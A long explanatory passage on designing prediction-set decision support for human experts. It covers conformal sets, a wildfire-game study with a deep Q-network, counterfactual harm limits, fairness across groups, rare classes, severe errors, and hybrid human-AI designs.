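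### Why the sets need a random boost

As with α, the designer can look for the best ε by having people use the system at different values. Since ε can be any number between 0 and 1, the designer can't test every value, so the search is feasible only if nearby values give similar results.

Without the boost, the tile with a score of 0.93 would be closed at any ε below 0.07 and open from 0.07 on. If that tile is a tempting mistake, the average reward could drop suddenly at that point. The boost makes the change gradual. It is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution, whose standard deviation σ was 0.01 in the experiment. With that σ, the tile is open 5% of the time at ε = 0.05, 32% at 0.06, 62% at 0.065 and always from 0.07.

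Straitouri and colleagues prove that this works for any set of scores. If ε changes to ε′, the probabilities of the possible action sets change by a total of at most

(2√2 / (σ√π)) × |ε − ε′|

The number of possible actions doesn't appear in this bound. They then show that the expected total reward changes by at most L × |ε − ε′|, where

L = (2√2 / (σ√π)) × r_max / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that gives later rewards slightly less weight. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because changing the set at one step can affect all later rewards, and the sets can differ at every step. A function with such a limit on its steepness is called Lipschitz continuous.

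With the experiment's values of σ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, L is about 1.6 million times r_max. The theorem would then allow a change of 0.01 in ε to change the total reward by up to 16,000 times r_max, although the total can never exceed 100 times r_max. The theorem therefore rules out sudden jumps but puts no useful limit on how steep the curve can be. For the search algorithm, the researchers set L to 150, which relies on people's results being far smoother than the proof guarantees.

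### Zooming in on the best ε

The algorithm is a bandit method, like those for choosing α, but it tests intervals instead of a fixed list of values.

1. Split the range of ε into two intervals, from 0 to 1/2 and from 1/2 to 1.
2. Have people play a number of games at the midpoint of each interval, and average their rewards.
3. Drop every interval whose average is below the highest one by more than (2 + L/2) times the interval's length.
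4. Cut the remaining intervals in half and repeat with more games per interval, until the budget of n games runs out. Return the midpoint with the highest average.

In round k, each interval gets 2^(kβ) games, where β is a setting of the algorithm. The experiment used β = 2, which gives 4 games in the first round and 1,024 in the fifth. The rule for dropping intervals becomes stricter as they shrink. With L = 150, an interval drops out in the first round only if it is 38.5 points behind, but in the fifth round 2.4 points is enough.

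The guarantee concerns simple regret, which is the gap in expected reward between the best ε and the one the algorithm returns. Unlike the regret in the section on online learning, it ignores what people lose during the search. With a certain probability, the simple regret is at most of the order of

n^(−1/(d + β))

The number d is the zooming dimension, which describes how hard it is to single out the best ε. It is based on a count of how many intervals of length ρ are needed to cover all the values of ε whose expected reward is within ρ of the best. The zooming dimension is the smallest d for which this count grows no faster than ρ^(−d) as ρ shrinks. If reward falls steeply on both sides of a single peak, a few intervals are always enough and d is 0. If reward is the same everywhere, the count is 1/ρ and d is 1. With β = 2, halving the bound takes four times as many games when d is 0 and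 eight times as many when d is 1. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* contrasts this measure with the covering dimension, which depends on the range of options but not on their rewards.

However, the theorem provides no guarantee at β = 2, the setting used in the experiment, because the proof's formula for the probability that the bound fails gives a number above 1. A larger β can make the guarantee meaningful, but the bound then shrinks more slowly.

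The rate itself is plausible. Feng, Huang and Wang (2021), in *Lipschitz Bandits with Batched Feedback*, analyse a similar algorithm that narrows down intervals. Their bound on total regret implies the same rate, an average loss per round of order n^(−1/(d + 2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Their algorithm needs results only in a few large batches, which suits studies that recruit many people at once. *Dimension-Adaptive Batched Lipschitz Narrowing Without Knowing the Zooming Dimension* (2026) achieves the best possible exponent and number of batches with a method that doesn't require d to be known.

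Straitouri and colleagues tried their algorithm on the recorded wildfire games. Over 100 runs, it found a better ε than a method that divides the same budget evenly among 100 values. But these runs reused the same records, and one had a budget of 30,000 games, almost twice as many as people had played.

### The wildfire experiment

The game takes place on a forest map of 10 by 10 tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. At each step, a burning tile can set fire to its healthy neighbours, and tiles with more trees catch fire more easily. A fire goes out by itself after three steps. The player can put out one burning tile per step and aims to keep as many tiles healthy as possible. The system fades the burning tiles outside the action set, and the player can't select them.

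The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to estimate the total future reward of each action. The researchers trained it to play without human help, using 150,000 simulated games.

The researchers recruited 1,600 people through Prolific, and each person played ten games after a tutorial and a comprehension check. They assigned the games at random, with 400 games for each value of ε, so the same person played under several levels of agency. Differences in skill between groups are therefore less of a concern than in the comparison of strict and lenient systems. The study cost £5,280, including double pay for the top 10% of players.

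People did best at an ε of about 0.1. Their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people playing with all the tiles open and 2.31% higher than the agent's, so the system achieved complementarity.

### How much did people contribute?

Each tile that catches fire in this game subtracts one point, so the reward is negative and a gain of 29.65% means roughly 30% fewer tiles lost. As an invented example, suppose people on their own lose 50 tiles per game. They would lose 35.2 with the system, and the agent alone would lose 36.0. The agent alone would save 14.0 tiles, compared with 14.8 for the system, or about 94% of the improvement. This share doesn't depend on the starting number.

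The best setting was also close to the end of the scale where the agent decides everything. At ε = 0.1, players could choose only tiles that scored in roughly the top tenth of the range. The experiment is good evidence that people do better when a strong agent makes most of the decision for them, but weaker evidence that they do better than the agent would alone.

The 2.31% is also less certain than the 29.65%. Straitouri and colleagues compared the games with ε between 0.08 and 0.12 to the agent's games and found a significant difference (p = 0.01). But they appear to have picked this range because people did best in it, which probably inflates the lead. They also point out that, by design, people with the best ε do at least as well as people or the agent alone. This is because the range of ε runs from almost pure automation to full freedom. The small lead is therefore the only evidence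 for complementarity.

Even if the lead is real, producing it may not require a person. The players and the agent saw the same map, so the players can only have corrected weaknesses in the agent's scores, and a simple program choosing from the same action sets might have done so too. Before the study, the researchers used such programs as simulated players to decide which values of ε to test, but they don't report a comparison with the real participants.

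Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a task in which people did have information the agent lacked, because only the pilots knew where they wanted to land. Their system also discards low-scoring actions, but the pilot can still use any control. The system then carries out the remaining action closest to the pilot's input. In tests with 12 people playing a landing game and four flying a real quadrotor, this helped pilots do better than they or the agent could alone.

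No group in the wildfire study could override the action set, so the study doesn't show whether requiring players to choose from it helped. The system might have worked as well if players could still have clicked on the faded tiles. The study also had no group that was shown the agent's top choice as ordinary advice. The best evidence on optional advice in sequential tasks comes from other studies.

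### Advice that people follow only some of the time

Optional advice carries a risk in a sequence of decisions that it doesn't carry in a single decision. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who follows each recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise does what they usually do. In their main example, an algorithm recommends moving to a state that is valuable only if the person then makes the right next move. The recommendation could be a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing. A doctor who accepts it but then returns to their usual practice ends up in a bad state that they would have avoided by following their usual practice throughout.

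With a discount factor of 0.5, the doctor's usual practice in this example is worth 0.50. Following all the advice raises that to 0.55, but following each recommendation 90% of the time lowers it to 0.455. The advice does harm unless the doctor follows it at least 95% of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any level of partial compliance, there are tasks in which such advice does arbitrarily large harm. When decisions are independent of one another, partial compliance reduces the benefit but doesn't change which advice is best.

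Their remedy is to account for the person's compliance when choosing the advice. Sometimes the best recommendation is to carry on as before. In theory, advice chosen this way never makes people worse off than their usual practice. Ignoring compliance lost up to 13.34% of the achievable reward in a simulation of machine maintenance and up to 6.52% in a simplified medical model. The medical loss was close to zero when the doctor's habit was to give high doses, so a designer needs to know what people do when they ignore the advice. *AI Recommendation Systems for Lane-Changing Using Adherence-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same model to drivers.

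An action set reduces this risk by excluding habitual actions that the agent scores badly, but doesn't eliminate it. The wildfire agent scores each action on the assumption that the best possible play will follow, but a person makes the next move. With a small ε, that person has to stay close to the agent's choices, so the assumption is nearly right. With a larger ε, the set may include an action that works only if the player follows it up well. An intermediate ε could therefore be worse than either extreme, which is a good reason to test values on people.

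People can also learn from advice. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, gave participants a single tip for running a virtual kitchen. Their algorithm picks the rule that would most improve people's results if they followed it. In the harder version of the game, with 1,011 participants, the chef left after two rounds and the tip was "Server should cook twice". The server is slow at cooking, so the tip seemed wrong to many people and few followed it at first, but compliance more than doubled over four rounds. By the last round, 19% of participants shown the tip played perfectly, compared with less than 1% in every other group.

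These participants also discovered parts of the best strategy that the tip didn't mention. An action set might have made them play well sooner, but people can't try an action that the system has ruled out. The wildfire study doesn't show whether players learned anything they could use without the system, because it mixed levels of agency over only ten games.

Another tip in the kitchen experiment, "Sous-chef should plate twice," is part of the best strategy, yet people who saw it did worse than people who saw no tip. Bastani and colleagues suggest that it drew attention to the end of the game, when it was too late to improve much. A rule that is correct for an expert player can hurt someone who doesn't know the rest of the strategy, and a restriction that forces people to follow the rule could make this worse.

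Field data show that people at work often ignore advice when they are free to. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite an experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts seller, where merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time and reduced profitability by 5.77%. Their overrides raised profits on products with growing sales, for which the tool had little past data, but lowered profits on products in decline. A strict system would have prevented both the gains and the losses, so a designer might do better to restrict choices only for declining products.

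## Whom can a restricted choice harm?

A strict system can raise an expert's accuracy overall and still turn some correct answers into wrong ones. If the set is {cat}, an expert who correctly sees a dog has to answer "cat". If the picture shows a patient's rash, such a mistake harms that patient, even if the system corrected several other patients' diagnoses.

The hypothetical expert from the section on forced choice is right 75% of the time alone and 87.4% of the time with sets at α = 0.05, a net gain of 124 correct answers in 1,000 cases. Suppose the set omits the correct answer in 50 of the 1,000 cases, and the expert alone would have got 30 of those 50 right. The system then loses 30 correct answers, so it must gain 154 in the other cases. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish this system from one that gains 124 and loses none.

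### Defining the harm

In their work on counterfactual harm, Straitouri and colleagues define it for a single case as the expected value of

max{0, 1[right alone] − 1[right with the system]}

As before, 1[…] is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so the result is 1 only if the expert is right without the system and would have been wrong with it. The average over all cases is the share of cases in which the system does harm, here 30 in 1,000, or 3%.

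The definition follows a standard idea in philosophy, that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, made this idea a statistical measure. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80% alive, but the second treatment kills some patients who would have recovered untreated, about 10% of all patients, while the first kills nobody.

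Richens and colleagues start from the outcome with the action and ask what would have happened without it. Straitouri and colleagues instead start from the expert's unaided answer and ask what would have happened with the system. They argue that their version is more practical because nobody has to deploy a possibly harmful system to measure its harm. The definitions differ in which of the two answers the researcher observes, but averaged over all cases they give the same number, because both count the cases that the expert gets right alone and wrong with the system.

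### What unaided answers can reveal

Nobody observes both answers, so estimating harm takes an assumption. Counterfactual monotonicity, under which an expert who succeeds with a set would also succeed with any smaller set that contains the truth, is enough. The full list of labels is the largest set there is. An expert who is right alone will therefore stay right with any set that contains the truth, and will certainly be wrong with any set that omits it. So the system does harm exactly when

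the expert is right alone and the set omits the true label

Before anyone uses the system, a designer can count such cases from the classifier's scores, the true labels and some answers experts gave unaided. Under this assumption, harm can't exceed the rate at which sets omit the true label, so a designer who wants harm below 5% could aim for 95% coverage and collect no answers. But the answers may justify a larger α, because experts would have got some of the missed cases wrong anyway.

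Experiments can normally test only interventional monotonicity, the same claim about averages, which gives a range instead of a single figure:

P(right alone, truth outside the set) ≤ average harm ≤ P(right alone, truth outside the set) + P(wrong alone, truth in the set)

The extra term counts cases that the expert gets wrong alone, although the system can't harm anyone in those cases. It is included because the weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, limits how many errors the expert makes with the set, but not which cases they occur in. In the example, the set contains the truth in 950 cases, and the expert alone is wrong in 230 of those. Under the assumption, the expert makes at most 230 errors with the set in these 950 cases. In the worst case, all of these errors occur in cases that the expert would have got right alone, as with Ann in the earlier example. The upper bound is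 therefore 30 + 230 = 260 cases, or 26%, against a lower bound of 3%.

Testing the expert with the actual sets would narrow the range. The expert in the example makes only 76 errors when the set contains the truth, so harm can't exceed 30 + 76 = 106 cases. Straitouri and colleagues' proof first derives this tighter bound, then uses the errors the expert makes alone in place of those made with the set, so the result doesn't require a trial.

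### Setting a limit on harm

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends split conformal prediction from missed labels to other losses that have an upper bound and never increase as the prediction set grows. Harm under counterfactual monotonicity meets both conditions, because it drops from 1 to 0 once the set is large enough to include the true label. Straitouri and colleagues use the method to keep average harm at or below a limit η.

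1. Collect n calibration cases, each with a true label and an expert's unaided answer.
2. For each threshold on the conformal score, count the cases in which the expert was right and the set omits the truth. Call this number k.
3. Choose the smallest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ η.

With 99 calibration cases and η = 0.05, k + 1 can be at most 5, so the system may harm at most four of the cases.

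The added 1 stands for the next case, whose outcome is unknown. Suppose someone did know it and chose the smallest threshold that keeps average harm over all 100 cases at 5% or less. If the cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected harm is at most 5%. The designer, who doesn't know the outcome, assumes the worst and chooses a threshold at least as large. A larger threshold gives larger sets, which can't do more harm.

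For the same reason, every threshold above the chosen one also meets the limit. A designer can therefore use the data to pick whichever of these thresholds makes experts most accurate and still keep the guarantee. But like the coverage guarantee, this guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so a hospital that calibrates once may exceed the limit η.

The upper bound under interventional monotonicity is harder to control. As the set grows, the bound's first term falls but its second rises, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail almost completely for losses that go up and down. Straitouri and colleagues therefore split the limit in two and control each term separately. One part sets a minimum threshold and the other a maximum, and there may be no threshold that satisfies both.

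*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes another repair, which replaces each loss with the highest value it reaches at any larger threshold. That wouldn't help here because, with the full list, everyone who is wrong unaided counts towards the bound, so the repaired bound would never fall below the experts' own error rate. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives guarantees that depend on how much the chosen setting changes when one case is added to or removed from the data. But its guarantee for arbitrary bounded losses requires a setting with zero loss, which this bound doesn't have.

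### How much accuracy does a harm limit cost?

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on two sets of answers to the noisy ImageNet16H photographs. The first contains 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people. They used five classifiers and three of the set's four noise levels, and used the logit model to predict how accurate people would be with the system. The second is the large collection of answers from the comparison of strict and lenient systems. They could measure people's actual accuracy with the system from this set, but only for VGG-19 at noise level 110. They calibrated on a random tenth of the photographs, tested on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. They assumed counterfactual monotonicity in the main experiments.

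Every system that removed any labels did some harm. At noise level 110, the most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit on harm, so staying within the limit reduced accuracy. This trade-off was minimal at the two lower noise levels. The pattern was similar for all five classifiers and for a more complex conformal score.

The published curves contain few exact values, but other numbers in the paper allow an estimate of harm for VGG-19 at noise level 110. The upper bound on harm was about 23% at every threshold. At the smallest threshold, the set contains only the classifier's top label, and the bound is the rate at which the person alone is right and the classifier wrong, plus the rate at which the reverse is true. These rates differ by 7.5 percentage points, the gap between the classifier's 84.6% accuracy and the person's 77.1%. Since they add up to about 23%, they are about 8% and 15%. Forcing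 people to accept the top label would therefore lose about eight correct answers per hundred and gain about 15.

By the same figures, the upper bound on harm is loose. It is 23% both when the system offers only the top label, which does 8% harm, and when it offers the full list, which does none. The researchers had to test the bound with harm limits of 12% to 24%, slightly above people's own error rates at each noise level. A hospital that wants to limit harm to 1% or 5% would have to rely on the untestable assumption.

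The most accurate systems did far less harm than the top label alone. Straitouri and colleagues note that thresholds with harm close to 1% happened to give the highest accuracy. The trade-off therefore exists only between the full list and the best threshold, where accuracy rises by roughly ten points as harm rises from zero to about 1%. Past the best threshold, shorter sets do more harm and reduce accuracy.

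Part of the measured downside of the 1% limit also comes from the small calibration sets. With 120 photographs, the added 1 in the formula contributes 1/121, or 0.83%, which leaves almost no room for harm in the calibration data. With 360 or 600 photographs, the method more often allowed thresholds with harm close to 1%.

### Do all groups get the same help?

An average harm of 1% may fall evenly on everyone or mostly on one group. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether sets help people judge some groups better than others. They recruited 600 participants for three tasks:

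- naming the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second (20 classes), with groups by apparent age
- naming the occupation in a short biography (ten classes), with groups by gender
- naming the emotion in an actor's voice (eight classes), with groups by gender

The groups are made up of the people in the photographs, texts and recordings, not the participants. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 50 participants to each of four conditions: no help, conformal sets with one shared threshold, conformal sets with a separate threshold for each group, and sets from a non-conformal method that fixes their average size. All the sets aimed for 90% coverage. Each participant answered 20 practice questions and then 50 more. Participants could choose any label, so the system was lenient.

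Separate thresholds, the usual remedy for unequal coverage, brought the groups' coverage closer together but made the benefit less equal. The last column compares how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer for the most-helped and least-helped groups. A value of 1 means the sets helped both groups equally.

| Task | Threshold | Gap in coverage | Gap in average set size | Ratio of benefits |
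|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Shared | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Separate | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Shared | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Separate | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| Voices | Shared | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| Voices | Separate | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to the length of the sets. If the classifier is worse at recognising one group, a shared threshold gives that group lower coverage. Raising its coverage with a separate threshold means adding labels to its sets, while the easier group's sets get shorter. People do better with short sets, so the easier group gains most. Compared with no help, separate thresholds raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for photographs of younger people and lowered them by 9% for photographs of older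 people.

The fall for older people isn't statistically significant, and only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs showed them. The evidence for the general pattern is that it appeared in all three tasks. But set length can't be the whole explanation. On the biographies, the non-conformal sets were almost equally long for men and women (a gap of 0.01 labels), yet the ratio of benefits was 1.34, as unequal as with separate thresholds.

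In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared more methods by having language models answer in place of people. Across four tasks, benefits tended to be more equal when groups had similar set sizes, and less equal when they had similar coverage. The models ranked shared and separate thresholds in the same order as people had, but the sizes of the effects differed a lot. On the voices, separate thresholds gave the better-off group a 79% larger benefit when models answered and a 28% larger benefit when people did. Liu and colleagues recommend using a shared threshold for labels of similar difficulty, whichever group a person belongs to. Designers may not always be able to equalise set sizes, though. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) uses information theory to explain when large sets may be unavoidable.

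The case against equal coverage is weaker for a strict system. Cresswell and colleagues' participants could still give the right answer when the set omitted it. In a strict system they couldn't, and under counterfactual monotonicity all the harm comes from sets that omit the right answer. Raising the harder group's coverage would therefore reduce the harm to that group, even if its longer sets also helped less. A designer would have to decide whether the reduction in harm matters more than the loss of help, and no trial has measured both harm and help in a strict system.

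### Rare conditions

Cases with the same true label, such as patients with a particular disease, also form a group. If one patient in a thousand has a disease and the sets always omit it, every one of those patients gets a wrong diagnosis, but average harm rises by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, measured the problem on photographs of 1,081 plant species, most of them rare. Standard conformal sets reached 90% coverage overall with an average of only 1.57 labels. But for 421 species, the sets contained the right one no more than half the time. In a strict system, a botanist who recognised one of these plants would often be unable to name it. (The count is rough, because most species had fewer than ten test photographs.)

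Giving each species its own threshold solved this, but the sets grew to an average of 780 labels. With 90% coverage, a species needs at least nine calibration photographs to get a finite threshold. Species with fewer go into every set. Ding and colleagues propose two compromises:

- The first divides the classifier's score for each species by how common that species is, so that rare species need less evidence to enter the set. This gave an average of 2.57 labels and reduced the number of badly covered species from 421 to 180.
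- The second takes a weighted average of the shared threshold and the species' own. With 99% of the weight on the species' own threshold, the sets averaged 7.6 labels. The price is a weaker guarantee, of 80% coverage instead of 90%, although coverage in the experiments stayed close to 90%.

A designer can also give extra weight to chosen labels. When Ding and colleagues did this for 33 species at risk of extinction, coverage of those species improved, the sets became slightly longer, and coverage of the other species didn't noticeably fall. A hospital could do the same for dangerous diseases.

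Ding and colleagues simulated decision-makers rather than testing real people. They modelled two extremes, someone who always picks the right label if the set contains it and someone who picks from the set at random. Separate thresholds worked well only if most choices were made the first way. Compared with standard sets, the first compromise gave better results for the worst-served species and only slightly worse results for the best-served ones.

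### Severe errors

Some mistakes are also worse than others, but Straitouri and colleagues count every wrong answer equally. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (November 2026), Li and Yu count only severe errors, such as sending a patient with melanoma to routine follow-up. Their system turns each prediction set into a recommended action. They measure the share of severe cases that get a harmful action, because including healthy patients would lower the figure.

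The method adds a penalty for harmful actions when it builds the sets. On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset, it reduced severe errors from 4.68% to 0.54%, averaged over ten calibrations. The recommended actions became more cautious, and their average cost, on a scale that clinicians helped define, rose from 0.39 to 1.18.

Li and Yu then asked whether the data could prove that the rate was below 1%. On none of their three datasets could they do so, mainly because there were too few severe cases. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of n severe cases would contain no errors with probability 0.99ⁿ. This has to be very small before a clean record proves anything, and smaller still because Li and Yu tested many candidate rules and several groups of patients at once. The table shows how many severe cases they would have needed, even if the system had made no severe errors at all:

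| Images | Severe cases available | Needed for a 1% limit | Needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 366 | 1,233 | 242 |
| Skin lesions | 344 | 1,015 | 199 |
| Retinas | 65 | 918 | 180 |

At 5%, Li and Yu could certify the systems for chest X-rays and skin lesions as a whole. But they refused to certify the skin system for squamous cell carcinoma, a less common cancer, although it had made no errors on the 42 available cases. With so few cases, the true error rate could still have been as high as 21.6%.

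These numbers are much larger than those for conformal risk control, which can accept a 1% limit with 99 harm-free cases. Conformal risk control needs fewer cases because it keeps harm below the limit on average over calibration sets, while Li and Yu want to be 95% sure that every claim they certify is true. They would have needed only 459 chest X-ray cases if they had tested a single candidate rule, but they had fewer than that.

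The study used old images and modelled actions, so it doesn't show what doctors would do with the sets. The sets contained on average 6.2 of the eight possible skin diagnoses and 4.4 of the five grades of eye disease. Because they rule out so few options, they would often be of little use to a doctor as a shortlist, and this is also part of why they avoid severe errors.

### What about the people the system helps?

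A limit on harm can rule out a system that does far more good than harm. A 1% limit would rule out the invented system with α = 0.05, which loses 30 correct answers in 1,000 and gains 154. The limit would allow only two values of α from the earlier table, 0 and 0.01, and neither makes the expert more accurate. The patients whom the system with α = 0.05 would have helped could fairly complain that the limit counts only harm.

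Richens and colleagues prove that the average gain from an action equals its average benefit minus its average harm, and they suggest giving harm extra weight instead of forbidding it above some level. In the example, benefits outnumber harms by about five to one, so the system is worth using unless one lost answer matters more than about five gained ones. If counterfactual monotonicity fails as badly as the example allows, the system loses 106 answers and gains 230, and the ratio falls to about two to one. On the real photographs, forcing people to accept the classifier's top label also gives about two gained answers for each lost one, while the most accurate sets give perhaps ten or more.

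The count also depends on what the system replaces. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit them, and judges harm against a default outcome, which reasonable people can disagree about. Straitouri and colleagues take the unaided expert as the default. But if a hospital has used the system for years, its patients may reasonably expect the accuracy it provides. With that accuracy as the default, switching the system off would harm the 154 and benefit the 30.

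Weighing benefits against harms still treats one patient's correct diagnosis as making up for another's wrong one. This is easier to accept if nobody can predict who will be harmed. If the harm falls mainly on people with rare diseases, or on a group that the classifier recognises poorly, those patients would be better off in a hospital without the system, however good the overall ratio of benefit to harm. They have a stronger claim than the average patient to a separate limit on harm, but hospitals also have the fewest cases for verifying that such a limit is met for them.

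## What lies between a forced choice and free advice?

Designers can relax a system that restricts experts to the prediction set without letting them override every set. They can let experts choose from all the labels in certain cases, or help build the set. Someone still has to decide when the restriction applies, and a poor rule for this can reduce accuracy as much as poor overrides do.

### Opening the full list

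The smallest change to a forced choice is to offer all the labels when the prediction set is empty, as described earlier. The classifier's scores then determine when the expert is free to choose any label. Offering all the labels is better than offering just the classifier's top label only if experts are more accurate than the classifier in these cases. They may well be, since the classifier is least confident here, but a photograph too blurred for the classifier may also be too blurred for people. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez note that the system could offer a shorter list instead. Their experiment can't show which option is best, because both the strict and the lenient system offered all the labels when the set was empty.

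An off-switch leaves the decision to the expert. Straitouri and colleagues accept that experts should have one for extreme circumstances, but they don't say what counts as extreme. If experts switch the system off in a share q of cases and behave as before in the rest, overall accuracy can change by at most q. Among the cases in which the system stays on, the share of sets that omit the true label is at most α / (1 − q). With α = 0.05 and q = 0.02, that is 5.1%, so rare use of the switch barely affects the designer's calculations. If experts use it often, it is effectively the lenient system's "Other" button.

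A switch for the whole system is useful when the prediction sets become unreliable, for example because a hospital starts to see a new kind of patient. Staff can then turn the system off until someone has recalibrated it, but they first have to notice the problem. None of the experiments described so far included either kind of switch.

### Handing over cases without a set

Babbar and colleagues let a trained model decide which cases the expert should handle without a prediction set. This "deferral policy" learns from records of which cases experts get right, and tends to hand over cases where the expert is likely to do better than the classifier. The designer removes these cases from the calibration set and computes the threshold from the rest. The coverage guarantee then applies only to cases that come with a prediction set, and accuracy on the others depends entirely on the expert.

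The remaining sets can be much shorter. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, handing over 20% of cases reduced the average set from 3.75 labels to 2.36 at the same 90% target coverage. Handing over cases also shrinks the calibration set, so a designer who hands over a fifth of them needs 25% more calibration data to keep coverage equally stable.

Babbar and colleagues also give a proof that the sets contain fewer wrong labels whenever the classifier does better, on average, on the cases it keeps. But they assume that a higher average score for the true label also means a higher cutoff for entering the set, which isn't always true. Suppose the true label's score is 0.1 in five calibration cases, 0.4 in 50 and 0.9 in 45. At α = 0.06, the cutoff is 0.4. If the policy hands over 40 of the cases with 0.4, the average score rises from 0.61 to 0.75. But the five worst cases now make up 8% of the remaining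 60, so the cutoff has to fall to 0.1, and the sets get larger. A designer should therefore check that the sets shrink.

In the second experiment by Babbar and colleagues, people who used this system were right 76% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw a set with every photograph. Part of the gain comes from the three photographs described earlier, which had misleading sets. On the other 12, people with the shorter sets were right 88% of the time, compared with 81% for people with the longer ones. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

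The mistakes on these 12 photographs suggest that short sets have a drawback in a lenient system, because people may be more inclined to leave them. Both the longer and the shorter sets contained the right label, so anyone who left a set was wrong. People almost never left the longer sets. With the shorter sets, they chose a wrong label from the set only 6% of the time, but they also went outside the set about 6% of the time, which a strict system would have prevented. With 30 people per group and 12 photographs, this difference is only a hint.

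### Letting the expert go first

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* proposes a design in which the expert first lists plausible labels. The system then trims or extends this list, using one cutoff for labels the expert proposed and another for labels the expert left out.

The classifier scored the dog picture from the first section 0.50 for cat, 0.30 for dog, 0.15 for bear and 0.05 for bird. Suppose the expert proposes {dog, bear}, and the system keeps proposed labels that score at least 0.20 and adds other labels that score at least 0.40. The system drops bear and adds cat, so the joint set is {cat, dog}. An ordinary conformal predictor with a cutoff of 0.40 would return only {cat}. The paper proves that if the scores are correct probabilities, a rule of this form gives the smallest sets on average for any chosen pair of error rates.

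The designer chooses these two rates separately. One limits how often the system removes the true label from a list that contained it, and the other sets how often the system must add the true label to a list that lacked it. The designer splits the calibration cases by whether the expert's list contained the true label, then uses the standard conformal procedure to find a cutoff for each group. Overall coverage depends on both rates and on how often the expert's list contains the true label. On the noisiest ImageNet16H photographs, the human lists contained it 80% of the time. The system kept about 95% of these true labels and recovered about 70% of the missing ones, so overall coverage was about 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 90%.

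The table shows coverage and average length for several of the tests. The last column shows how long the AI's own sets had to be for about the same coverage.

| Task and length of the human list | Human list | Joint set | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, noise 125, two labels | 80%, 2.00 labels | 90%, 1.49 labels | 91%, 1.65 labels |
| Photographs, noise 95, one label | 93%, 1.00 | 98%, 1.43 | 98%, 2.27 |
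| Diagnosis with GPT-5, two labels | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o, two labels | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |

The joint sets were shorter than the AI's own in every row, so the human lists contributed something. With the weaker language model, GPT-4o, the system needed longer sets to raise coverage.

However, no one wrote these lists for the system. For the photographs, each list held the most common answers from several annotators rather than one person's answers. The patients were synthetic, and their "human" diagnoses came from a rule-based program. The study also didn't measure how accurately people would choose from the joint set.

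If the expert proposes a single label and then must choose from the joint set, the first rate works much like a limit on counterfactual harm. At 5%, the system would rule out at most one in 20 of the expert's correct answers. It could still cause harm by adding a wrong label that the expert then prefers.

Both guarantees assume that experts keep writing lists as they did during calibration, but an expert who knows that the system will add missing labels may write shorter lists. The paper therefore includes a version that adjusts the cutoffs after every case. With a 5% limit, each wrongly removed label loosens the cutoff for proposed labels by 0.95 of a step, and each correctly kept one tightens it by 0.05 of a step. These changes balance when the error rate is 5%, so the long-run rate approaches the target even if experts change their habits. The system must be given the true label after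 every case, which few hospitals could arrange.

### Using the set to choose the experts

With several experts, the set can also determine whose answers count. Paat and Shen's algorithm selects experts using their first answers and confusion matrices. It finds the label in the set with the strongest support and keeps only the experts whose answers support it. Those experts choose again, this time from the set, and the majority decides.

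Suppose two experts say "cat" and one says "dog". Within the set {cat, dog}, the first two recognise cats 70% of the time, so each has odds of 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3, and their combined support is (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4. The third recognises dogs 90% of the time, which gives odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The algorithm therefore ranks "dog" above "cat" and consults only the third expert again.

In simulations with answers from CIFAR-10H, five experts reached between 98.1% and 98.5% accuracy, depending on the classifier. A single expert reached 95.2% alone and between 96.6% and 97.7% with the strict system of Straitouri and colleagues.

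The final vote adds little, however. If every expert recognises each label more than half the time, the algorithm keeps only those who have already given the preferred answer. They will mostly repeat it, and an expert who saw something the others missed has no vote. The algorithm thus resolves the disagreement before the vote, using statistics about the experts' past answers.

The only formal guarantee is coverage. The simulations on CIFAR-10H used an α of 0.1% or less, so the sets almost never omitted the true label but contained about four to six of the ten labels. The simulations therefore give little evidence about what would happen with short sets that sometimes exclude the true label.

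### When some mistakes cost far more than others

The designs so far treat every wrong label as equally bad. In medicine, the harm from a mistake depends on the treatment that follows and on what the patient really has.

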